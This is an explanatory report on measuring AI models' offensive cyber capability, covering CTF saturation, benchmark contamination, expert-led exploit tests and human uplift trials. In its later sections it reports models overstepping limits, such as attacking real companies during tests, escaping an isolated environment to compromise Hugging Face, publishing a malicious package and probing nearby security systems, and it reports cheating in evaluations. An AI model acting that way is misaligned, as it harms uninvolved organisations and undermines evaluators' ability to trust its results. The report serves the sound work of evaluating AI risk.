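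OpenAI says that when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts refusals as successes, along with answers that deliberately leave out dangerous details. The GPT-5.3-Codex card explains this in its section on biology, a field where the effect can be large. On one set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% on its actual answers and 83.8% with refusals counted as successes. The expert baseline was 80%, so the model beat it only when refusals were counted as successes.

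Counting refusals as solves is cautious, but the score becomes uninformative when a model refuses nearly every task, as Claude Fable 5 did, because any such model would score close to 100%. Developers can instead test a version that rarely refuses, but outside testers with access only to the public model can't. Readers shouldn't treat a low score from these testers as evidence of low capability without also knowing how many tasks the model refused.

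## What happens when models solve nearly all the challenges?

Once models solve nearly every challenge in a set, the set is saturated, and developers can no longer use it to show that a new model lacks a dangerous capability. This happened to OpenAI's CTF tests in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on a set that OpenAI had rebuilt to be harder. OpenAI still rated the model below Critical because it could not complete attacks on real, well-protected software. GPT-6 Astra could complete such attacks, and in September OpenAI rated it Critical and retired the CTF set.

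### Why a saturated test stops helping

A developer can rule out a capability when a model scores below a cutoff that a dangerous model would almost certainly reach. If every new model clears the cutoff, the developer can no longer use the test to rule the capability out.

Raising the cutoff doesn't help for long, because a set of challenges has a maximum score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is Critical. It expects 99% of Critical models to score above 95% on its CTF set, along with 97% of models that are only High. If the new model scores above 95%, the chance that it is Critical rises only from 20% to 20.3%.

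Small differences near the maximum score can even rank models in the wrong order. Irregular has a set of 22 medium and hard challenges. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 at least once, while OpenAI's card for Astra, a newer model, reports that it solved 20. Someone who saw only these results would have rated Sol above Astra, even though Astra is the stronger model.

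Scores can also level off below 100% because of faults in the test. In SEC-Bench Pro, models try to find flaws in two JavaScript engines, the parts of browsers that run code from web pages. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grader could not reliably identify which flaw had caused a crash, so its errors capped scores. Without a further check, a developer could easily mistake that cap for the limit of the model's ability. OpenAI added an AI agent that reviews each attempt and checks whether repairing the intended part of the code stops the crash.

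### GPT-5.6 Sol and the rebuilt CTF set

By the time OpenAI tested Sol and the two cheaper models released with it, Terra and Luna, most of its original CTF challenges had become too easy. It put together a new set of 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, even with a lot of compute. Only five months after GPT-5.3-Codex was released, Sol scored 96.7% on the new set, the equivalent of leaving about two challenges unsolved.

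That jump probably overstates the progress somewhat. Some challenges will be in the set because GPT-5.3-Codex was unlucky on them, and others because they exposed a weakness specific to that model. The challenges are also public, so later models could have been trained on their solutions. Neither problem affected the rating much, because OpenAI had treated weaker models as High since February and Sol also did slightly better than its predecessors on CVE-Bench.

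A new challenge set also needs a new cutoff. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but that model scored poorly on the new set, which was designed to be hard for it. The High cutoff on the new set would therefore have to be low to be consistent with the earlier decision. Sol's 96.7% isn't directly comparable with the 76% that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored in November 2025, because the two sets differ greatly in difficulty.

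Sol, Terra and Luna all exceeded the High cutoff. OpenAI could not tell from their scores whether any of them was Critical, so it tested them on real software.

### How VulnLMP kept Sol below Critical

In a CTF challenge, the solver knows that a flaw exists and that someone has found a way to exploit it. In VulnLMP, an internal OpenAI test, the model had no such assurance. OpenAI gave it widely used, hardened software, including browsers, and tools to pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days. The model had to choose where to look, build its own tools, discard misleading crashes and try to turn a real flaw into a working attack.

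OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead. It gave more credit only when the evidence was reproducible and a verifier outside the model's control confirmed the effect. These checks matter in a test without a planted flag, because a model can easily find something that looks like a serious flaw but is harmless.

Sol found credible flaws in hardened software and, in some cases, gained limited control over the program. It also made progress on a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash its target. But it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI thought Sol searched widely enough but fell short mainly because it was poor at deciding which leads deserved more work and at turning crashes into something an attacker could use.

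OpenAI counted these results as evidence that Sol was High but not Critical. They are far more relevant to the Critical definition than a CTF score, because that definition concerns unknown flaws in hardened systems. However, the conclusion that Sol was not Critical rests on a failure that may be partly due to the setup or the time allowed. People also supervised and redirected the campaigns, so the model did not achieve the partial successes entirely on its own.

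Irregular's tests make Sol look closer to OpenAI's Critical threshold. Sol found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a common mobile operating system. These findings are consistent with OpenAI's rating of Sol below Critical, because a Critical model must produce exploits of every severity in many hardened systems, and Irregular still found Sol limited against hardened targets. But the rating depended heavily on how OpenAI interpreted "many" and "hardened", and it defines neither with a number.

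The saturated CTF set still had one use, which was to show that the smaller models were weaker than Sol. OpenAI had concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical threshold, and it extended that conclusion to Terra and Luna partly because they scored lower on the set. If the strongest model in a family can't do something, weaker ones probably can't either. This reasoning only works while the smaller models score clearly lower, so it would fail once the whole family scored near 100%.

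### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Astra's rating changed in two steps. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company had concluded the night before it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of test results and on expert assessments.

OpenAI had applied the same precautionary reasoning to GPT-5.3-Codex in February. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI stressed the assessment was preliminary and had not yet classified Astra as Critical. But it paused any work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

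By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and wrote that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It had never said that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex met the High threshold. The stronger claim required results that a less dangerous model would be unlikely to produce, and a near-perfect CTF score is not such a result.

OpenAI retired its CTF set and CVE-Bench because they were saturated. Two months after using VulnLMP to rate Sol below Critical, it also replaced that test with new automated tests and expert-supervised work, so nobody can compare the two models on the test that decided Sol's rating. OpenAI partly made up for this by running Sol on the new automated tests too.

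### The tests that replaced CTFs

OpenAI adopted four public benchmarks and two internal ones. The table leaves out SEC-Bench Pro, whose scores OpenAI plotted in a chart. Sol's ExploitBench score comes from The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*, and Astra's ExploitGym score from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
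|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, Internal Port | Exploit 20 flaws in the same engine that became public between June and August 2026 | Well below Astra | Well above Sol |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in a wide range of software | Below Astra | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what 262 program files do without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
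| Sandbox Bench | Exploit 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 (4.5%) | 10 of 22 (45.5%) |

Astra saturated two of the replacement benchmarks as soon as OpenAI tested it on them. It scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. On SRE-Bench, it solved all but about two of the 262 files, counting the best of four attempts. These scores show that Astra is better than Sol but not by how much, and the two benchmarks won't distinguish Astra from its successors.

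SRE-Bench's developers wrote its programs privately, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. However, the 262 files are versions of only 19 programs, with differences in such things as compiler settings and protection against analysis. Understanding one version helps a model with the others, so the test provides much less independent evidence than the number of files suggests.

Even after a solve rate reaches its maximum, a developer can measure the resources used for each success. On SRE-Bench, Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol. Lower token use matters for thresholds about scale because it could let an attacker with a fixed budget attempt more targets.

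Models are much further from solving all of ExploitGym's challenges. The model starts with a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to build an exploit that runs code on a remote machine. It gets no credit for partial progress. OpenAI limited the model's tokens but not its time.

Harder tests are also more dangerous to run, because a model that can pass them may attack systems other than its target. In an earlier incident, agents running ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For Astra, OpenAI used a newer version of the test that stays offline and doesn't let the model install software during a run. It also built a simulated version of the hardest tasks, with security systems nearby that the model was not supposed to attack. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never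 did. A developer needs to know about such attempts before trusting a solve rate, since a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task.

Sandbox Bench keeps the CTF format. The model receives source code and an isolated environment, and has to recover a protected flag. But nobody planted the flaws, and OpenAI reports that all but one were unknown to the software's makers. Astra succeeded against 4 of 5 runtimes (software that runs other programs), 5 of 14 file parsers and 1 of 3 proxies that control outgoing network traffic. If Astra and the comparison model were equally good, a gap as wide as 10 successes to 1 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

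Because the set has only 22 targets, Astra's success rate on similar software could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 65%. The set will also become outdated quickly. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers, and once they publish fixes, later models may learn the answers in training.

### How old flaws inflated a perfect score

Astra's result on ExploitBench shows how contamination can work even when a model hasn't memorised the answer to the challenge. In one run OpenAI describes, Astra received a description of a 2023 flaw and the patch that fixed it, but failed to produce a working exploit. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used that to run its own code in the engine.

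This run earned full credit under ExploitBench's rules but would have failed under ExploitGym's, which accept only the intended flaw. Astra's perfect score therefore depends partly on the scoring rule. OpenAI also warned that exposure to old flaws might have inflated the score.

Many organisations run out-of-date software, and a model that remembers old flaws could still help an attacker break into it. This matters somewhat for the High threshold, which covers "operationally relevant" flaws, but little for Critical, which requires the model to find unreported flaws.

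Contamination also matters more for the decision about Astra than it did for deep research in 2025. Leaving contaminated solves in deep research's score only made it harder to rule out High. With Astra, OpenAI wanted to establish that the model had the capability, and solves from memory would have counted as evidence of that capability without demonstrating it.

So OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious flaws in the same JavaScript engine, all made public between June and August 2026. The Indian Express gives Astra's knowledge cutoff as 30 April, so the published accounts of these flaws came too late for its training data. On this set, Astra ran its own code far more often than Sol did and used far fewer tokens. Its lead over Sol therefore did not come only from remembering old flaws.

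During this test, Astra also found two previously unreported flaws that were not on the list and used them in its attacks. These matter more than the intended flaws for the Critical threshold, because the definition describes finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

OpenAI will need a set of newer flaws as soon as it trains a model on data from after August 2026. Each new set will differ somewhat in difficulty, so OpenAI will have to work out again what a given score means. Each of the 20 flaws is worth 5 percentage points, so OpenAI can learn little from small changes in score between versions.

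### The browser and the operating system

The evidence closest to the Critical definition came from work that OpenAI's security experts supervised. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. It gave the model a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Researchers working with an AI agent normally give it that kind of help, so a success without it is stronger evidence of what the model can do alone.

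Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the version Astra had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so OpenAI asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack started when the browser opened a web page and let Astra run commands on the computer itself. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and, within 12 hours, went from an ordinary user's access to full control.

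Astra's middling scores on ExploitGym and Sandbox Bench don't negate a result like this. The Critical definition is about what a model can do, and a confirmed exploit is more direct evidence of that than an average score across tasks.

The evidence still doesn't fully match the definition, because one browser and one operating system aren't obviously "many" hardened systems. The previously unknown flaws found in the other tests strengthen the case, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI probably had good reason to act anyway, since missing a Critical model would be the worse mistake. A critic could fairly reply that OpenAI should then say how many systems it counted and how hardened each one was.

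The time Astra took also shows why expert-led tests are better at establishing a capability than at ruling it out. If OpenAI had stopped the browser test after 24 hours, it would have recorded a failure. Sol might also have succeeded in VulnLMP with more time, although that test ran for several days. OpenAI describes the browser and operating-system work only for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how Sol would have done with the same instructions, tools and helpers.

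### Testing after Critical

In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a version of Astra specialised for security work, which OpenAI again rated Critical. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI's researchers also used it to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws.

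Counts like these have an advantage over a private solve rate, because the software's makers can confirm the flaws. Mozilla has already released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws. But nobody can turn 81 flaws into a success rate, or compare that total fairly with another model's, without knowing how much software the researchers searched, how much computing power they used and how much they helped the model.

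OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) no longer has a group of cyber tests for the High level. It divides its cyber tests into those that inform the assessment of Critical capability and those that are only informational. OpenAI still has a separate group of High-level tests for AI self-improvement, where models have only begun to reach that level.

OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol met the Critical cyber threshold. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points out that OpenAI has no higher level to test for. He read the results as a moderate improvement over GPT-6 Astra, though outside results were mixed: AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while Irregular's tests showed no improvement. Under OpenAI's framework, the amount of improvement doesn't affect the rating. Like the challenges, the rating scale is saturated, so a model far more dangerous than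 GPT-6.2 Astra would get the same label.

Harder tests may not stay unsolved for long. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), covers Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers did not deliberately leave any way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

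Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it gave them no passwords. The perfect scores therefore don't show that either model could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version of the simulation. On the current version, the models differ mainly in cost, with a median of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

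## Do solve rates track real-world attack capability?

Solve rates and real-world attack capability have risen together, but a solve rate poorly predicts what a particular model could do to a real target. Models with nearly the same scores on short challenges have differed widely on longer attacks. One model that solved every short challenge in a set got into fewer than one in ten real products. Low scores can also mislead, since attackers were already using AI successfully in 2025, when leading models solved about half or less of several standard cyber benchmarks.

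### What a CTF challenge leaves out

A CTF solve rate does not measure the effort an attacker wastes on targets with no usable flaw, or the judgment it takes to give up on them. Testers only point the model at machines they know to be vulnerable, which *PACEbench* (2025), a paper introducing a more realistic benchmark, calls a "presumption of guilt". Anyone attempting the bakery challenge knows that the shop has a flaw that leads to the flag. A criminal looking at a real bakery's website does not know whether there is a usable flaw, and may spend a week on a site that has none.

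The Frontier Model Forum also points out that testers tell a model exactly what to capture, while a real attacker works in ambiguous conditions and has to decide what is worth taking.

OpenAI says CTFs miss several abilities, including inventing false identities for phishing, keeping up a cover, adapting to an opponent and working through messy data. It regards these as the abilities that turn a single exploit into a large operation that can survive setbacks.

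*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper about a competition-winning agent called CAI, calls stand-alone CTF challenges obsolete as a test and says that the gap between CTF performance and operational security "remains significant". It criticizes researchers for tuning their agents to capture flags, which can raise scores without adding the skills they are meant to measure. It also lists complications that competitions lack, such as ambiguous alerts, many false alarms and opponents who adapt. The first two mostly affect defenders, so they are more relevant to whether an agent could protect a network than to whether it could attack one.

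How well an agent attacks or defends depends partly on its opponent. Another paper with the same main title, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), covers AI agents in attack/defence contests, where teams protect their own machines while attacking others. Attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time, while defending agents patched successfully 54.3% of the time. The defenders' advantage disappeared under operational constraints. An ordinary CTF can't measure any of this, because nobody is defending the target.

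CTF challenges can measure some kinds of stealth, although most public sets don't. Some of the 50 private challenges that Rodriguez and colleagues used at Google DeepMind required the model to act without setting off detection software, and success still meant finding a flag. Irregular also tests evasion this way. It is much harder to fit target selection or weeks of patient work into an exercise with one planted answer.

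### Short challenges and longer attacks

Irregular has tested OpenAI's models on short challenges and on longer, more realistic attacks, so its results offer a direct check on the criticism. It uses three sets of tests:

- Atomic challenges are the closest to an ordinary CTF. Each has a single, well-defined objective in network attacks, vulnerability research or evasion.
- CyScenarioBench contains attacks with several stages, in which the model has to plan, obey constraints and recover when something goes wrong.
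- FrontierCyber uses current commercial and open-source products with their normal defences. Nobody has planted a flaw, and Irregular doesn't tell the model where to look.

The table gives average success rates for the atomic challenges and the number of challenges solved for the other two sets. Sol appears twice because its results in OpenAI's later card for Astra come from changed versions of both sets.

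| Model | Network attacks | Vulnerability research | Evasion | CyScenarioBench | FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 80% | 53% | 1 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88% | 73% | 48% | 5 of 11 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular's first report | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 | 19 of 197 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Astra's card | – | – | – | 6 of 10 | 34 of 226 |
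| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 | 86 of 226 |

GPT-5.3-Codex is the clearest case for the view that CTFs overstate danger. It did well on the atomic network and vulnerability challenges but finished none of the multi-stage attacks. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it often identified a plausible way in, then lost track of its plan between stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular wrote that its results measured assisted reasoning, "not real-world attack effectiveness".

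One month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored almost the same on the atomic challenges and completed five multi-stage attacks. The atomic scores did not predict this result. GPT-5.2 Thinking had the highest atomic average of the first three models in the table but completed only one attack.

The jump from none to five probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 11% of its attempts on average, so a small gain in reliability could have turned several failures into challenges "solved at least once". Different agent software might also have improved GPT-5.3-Codex's results.

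Over a longer period, the two kinds of score did rise together. Between GPT-5.4 Thinking and Astra, the average on vulnerability research rose from 73% to 100%, and the number of completed scenarios rose from 5 of 11 to 9 of 10. Evasion scores were the exception, staying between 48% and 56% while models went from completing almost none of the scenarios to nearly all of them. Perhaps the scenarios require little stealth, in which case completing them is also weak evidence that a model could stay hidden in a closely monitored network.

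A model can solve every short challenge and still fail most of those in FrontierCyber, which test attacks on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved every atomic challenge but fewer than 10% of the FrontierCyber challenges. Astra solved 38%, and OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

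These low percentages are still serious because every success is a break-in to something people use. In one, Sol exploited an unknown flaw in a popular database server that Irregular estimated would take an experienced practitioner several days to find and exploit. In another, Sol noticed a fix that developers had made to their code 55 minutes before the test began. It worked out that the installed version was still vulnerable and finished its attack five hours after the fix, four days before users received the repaired version. A CTF built around a predetermined, old flaw doesn't test whether a model can attack this quickly after a fix appears.

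Sol's two FrontierCyber results also show how unstable such scores are. Sol went from 19 solved challenges to 34 when the set grew by 29. If the old challenges and Sol's results on them stayed the same, Sol solved about half of the new challenges, compared with a tenth of the old ones. Irregular may have added easier targets or found a better way to run the model.

The mismatch also appears outside OpenAI's models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares CyScenarioBench results across companies in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench but completed only 29.2% of its CyScenarioBench runs.

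### Scores and flaws found in real software

Another way to check a benchmark is to see whether models with higher scores find more flaws in widely used software. Epoch AI tried this for Mythos Preview. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The gap between the two models didn't show on older tests because both scored close to the maximum.

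Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of companies through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026, when the programme began, and 262% above it in May.

This is weaker evidence that the benchmarks had measured something real than it first appears. Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so companies were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

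In curl, however, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had reportedly already been using several AI code scanners, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than those tools.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index test exploitation, so the scores agree with the practical evidence on that skill. A model usually needs both skills to solve a CTF challenge, so a developer can't tell from a rising solve rate whether the model has become better at finding unknown flaws.

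### Why a solve rate can understate danger

Testers often fail to elicit a model's best performance. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from Palisade Research, points out that later work has repeatedly got much higher performance from models that earlier evaluations had rated as weak. To address this, Palisade let many teams compete to get the best AI performance in two hacking contests. Criminals can find effective methods in a similar way without organising a contest, because many of them will try different tools and the successful methods can spread.

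Astra's results show that two good tests can give very different results for the same model. A developer that relied only on Irregular's result against hardened targets could have concluded that Astra was incapable of the browser attack it carried out in OpenAI's own test. However, Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened".

A solve rate also counts every challenge equally, while many attackers need only one success. In its first report, Irregular found that Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges. An attacker using Sol on 20 of those challenges, chosen at random, would have almost a 90% chance of solving at least one. Those odds would help a criminal willing to steal from any vulnerable company, but not one who must get into a particular bank.

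Money widens the gap between solve rates and real-world attack capability. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that the best AI may become too expensive for defenders to use on everything they must protect, while attackers can still afford to concentrate it on a few targets. Testers, like defenders, have to spread their budget, in their case over a whole set of challenges. Falling prices also increase the danger without changing the solve rate. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per success was about a third of Sol's, so an attacker with a fixed budget could expect roughly three times as many successes with Astra.

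The biggest factor that solve rates leave out may be the attacker's own skill. In a hypothetical example, an attack has ten steps. A model completes each of eight steps 95% of the time, but each of the other two only 30% of the time. Working alone, it would finish the attack about 6% of the time. If a skilled person took over the two hard steps and completed each 90% of the time, the pair would succeed about 54% of the time. The solo score would greatly understate how much the model could help a skilled attacker.

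Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* makes the same argument from its own tests, in which only one of 18 models could carry out an attack from beginning to end. The consultancy, which has a commercial interest in cyber defence, argues that a model can be dangerous without reaching that point, because one that can do only part of an intrusion still saves an attacker time and expertise. That is a sound objection to using autonomous tests for uplift thresholds, but establishing how much a particular model helps requires a study with people.

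### Trials with people

In an uplift trial, researchers give some people access to AI, withhold it from others, and compare their results on the same tasks. Meta published an early cyber uplift trial in 2024, but models were so much weaker then that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

RAND ran the largest recent trial, which AISI commissioned to study attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges formed three complete attack chains of differing difficulty.

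Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and the technical group was 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either.

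The trial was probably too small to rule out an important effect. If half of the participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them, and the margin of error on the 18-point difference could be as large as 22 points either way. The result is therefore compatible with anything from no uplift to a very large one. RAND would have needed roughly 100 to 120 novices in each group to reliably detect a true 18-point effect.

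Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. They think it mainly gave people basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than improving their work at every stage. No solve rate measures this kind of help, because a model working alone doesn't need encouragement to start.

Refusals also affected the outcome, because the trial tested models with their safeguards on. Half of the people with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests.

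GPT-5's strong record in live competitions makes the weak results of RAND's participants more surprising. The tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the model was also used differently. In the competitions, specialists ran the model and had it solve the challenges itself, while RAND's participants had to ask a chatbot the right questions and carry out the answers. A model with a high solve rate doesn't help a novice much if the novice can't use it the way the testers did.

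That obstacle has since become much smaller. RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each CTF challenge in under an hour, for a total of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process got stuck. In at least one case, a model used progress that another model had left on the target, which made its attack faster and cheaper.

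RAND did not recruit novices to run the agent, so this was not a second trial. But it suggests that when an agent can solve a challenge almost unaided, its solve rate is a rough minimum for the uplift it can give a novice on that task. The solve rate doesn't limit uplift, because a skilled user working with the agent may succeed where the agent alone would fail.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, 2026) studied how much a language model helps people with reverse engineering, one of the main CTF categories. It covered 109 hours of recorded work by 24 experts and 24 novices. The experts hardly improved with the model, but the novices understood software about twice as fast and reached the experts' level, mostly by having the model summarise what parts of a program did.

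EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a summary from a French research institute, adds that finding vulnerabilities was the worst use of the models, because false alarms damaged people's trust and performance. So the same AI could greatly help a novice understand a program but hinder the search for a flaw in it. A reverse-engineering solve rate would combine both effects into one number. The study's models will also have been older than the ones that later found unknown flaws in real products, so its finding about vulnerabilities may no longer hold.

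Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest had a larger sample but provides weaker evidence about the effect of AI assistance. According to Help Net Security, about 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, and the advantage was greatest on medium-difficulty challenges. Teams were not assigned at random, so those that built an AI agent may have been more committed or more skilled to begin with.

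Who gained most depends on the measure. The advantage in solve rate was smallest among the best teams, but SecurityBrief reports that elite teams had the largest gain in output, completing up to 4.1 times as many tasks in the same time, compared with up to 1.4 times across all participants. The choice of measure matters because some capability thresholds concern whether novices can do something they couldn't do before, and others concern scale, which depends on how much more an expert can get done in a day.

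### Misuse and break-ins during tests

Real misuse ought to be the best check on solve rates, but there is little systematic data on it. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) notes that leading models scored around 50% or below on benchmarks such as Cybench and CVE-Bench, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had both published evidence of attackers using AI frequently and successfully. The paper takes this discrepancy as a sign that the benchmarks miss important complexities of real attacks.

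A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that a criminal can use a model only for the tasks it does well, so a model with a 50% score can already be useful. Misuse can also succeed without causing severe harm. The reports show that a model with a middling solve rate can still be harmful, but they can't show what score would make it capable of causing a catastrophe.

Nobody can yet compare models' solve rates with the damage caused by their misuse. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and threat analysts build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity, which would be a first step. Even then, the analysis would be difficult because developers add stronger safeguards to their more capable models. The models with the highest solve rates might therefore appear in fewer attacks than weaker models with no safeguards.

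Accidents during testing have provided more direct evidence. The Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, began when its models used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic checked its own records in response. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models working on CTF challenges had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

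Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration meant that they did, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. The three incidents involved different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised in every run that the company was real, but did not stop for that reason.
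- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get into more of that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

These incidents weaken the claim that CTF skills don't transfer to real attacks. The models were trying to solve CTF challenges, and the same behaviour got them into production systems that nobody had set up for the exercise. They had to choose their own targets, and Mythos 5 kept working through a long series of obstacles to publish its package.

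They are much weaker evidence that a model with a high score on hard challenges is highly dangerous. Anthropic reports that the models used basic techniques and exploited no complex flaws. A model with a far lower professional-tier score might have got into the same systems, because real networks include targets that are much easier than professional CTF challenges. The research model succeeded against one target among thousands, which also shows that a low success rate gives the public little protection when a model can keep searching.

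The lack of defenders in CTFs turned out to be only partly unrealistic. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, much as if they had no defenders. But the public registry's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, which limited the damage, and an undefended challenge would not include that kind of response.

Six runs out of 141,006 is not a success rate for attacks on real systems, because most runs never led to a real system and the models were looking for a flag rather than victims. The Hugging Face incident is also hard to convert into a probability, but it shows more about advanced ability than the Claude incidents do, because OpenAI's models had to exploit a previously unknown flaw.

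Cheating can also distort solve rates. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### The case for keeping CTFs

The simplest argument for CTFs is that they are quick to run. RAND's human trial took five months, while its agents needed less than an hour per challenge. A developer can run a CTF set on every new version of a model and repeat it when the tools improve. Because the scoring is automatic, a change in the score usually reflects the model or the setup rather than variation in human judgment.

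More realistic tests are less consistent. RAND wants future evaluations to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but acknowledges that such tests are far more complex and expensive, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. A model could score 60% against one team and 20% against another. Tests with automated defenders would be easier to repeat, but a model might learn to predict how those defenders respond.

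The more important argument for using CTFs is that they can rule out a dangerous capability early, which is how Google DeepMind used them for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If CTFs are easier than real attacks, as critics say, this argument is stronger, because failing an easier test is better evidence that a model lacks the capability.

Irregular's results only partly support it. No model in the table did poorly on both network attacks and vulnerability research but well on the multi-stage scenarios. However, the table contains only strong models, so it can't show how often a weak one would do better than its testers expected. Which models get flagged also depends on the cutoff. If a developer had averaged the scores for the three atomic categories and used a cutoff of 75%, it would have flagged GPT-5.2 Thinking, which completed one scenario, and cleared GPT-5.4 Thinking, which completed five. A cutoff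 of 60% would have flagged both.

The evidence therefore supports using a low CTF score, with good elicitation and a low cutoff, to conclude that a model can't mount a severe attack by itself, but not to rule out uplift. People in the reverse-engineering study benefited from models without needing them to complete the whole task, and attackers in 2025 found uses for models that failed half of their benchmarks.

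Trials with people are more relevant to uplift, but they have so far been too slow to guide release decisions. By the time RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026, the models it used were several generations old, and four weeks later RAND's own results with newer agents superseded the trial.
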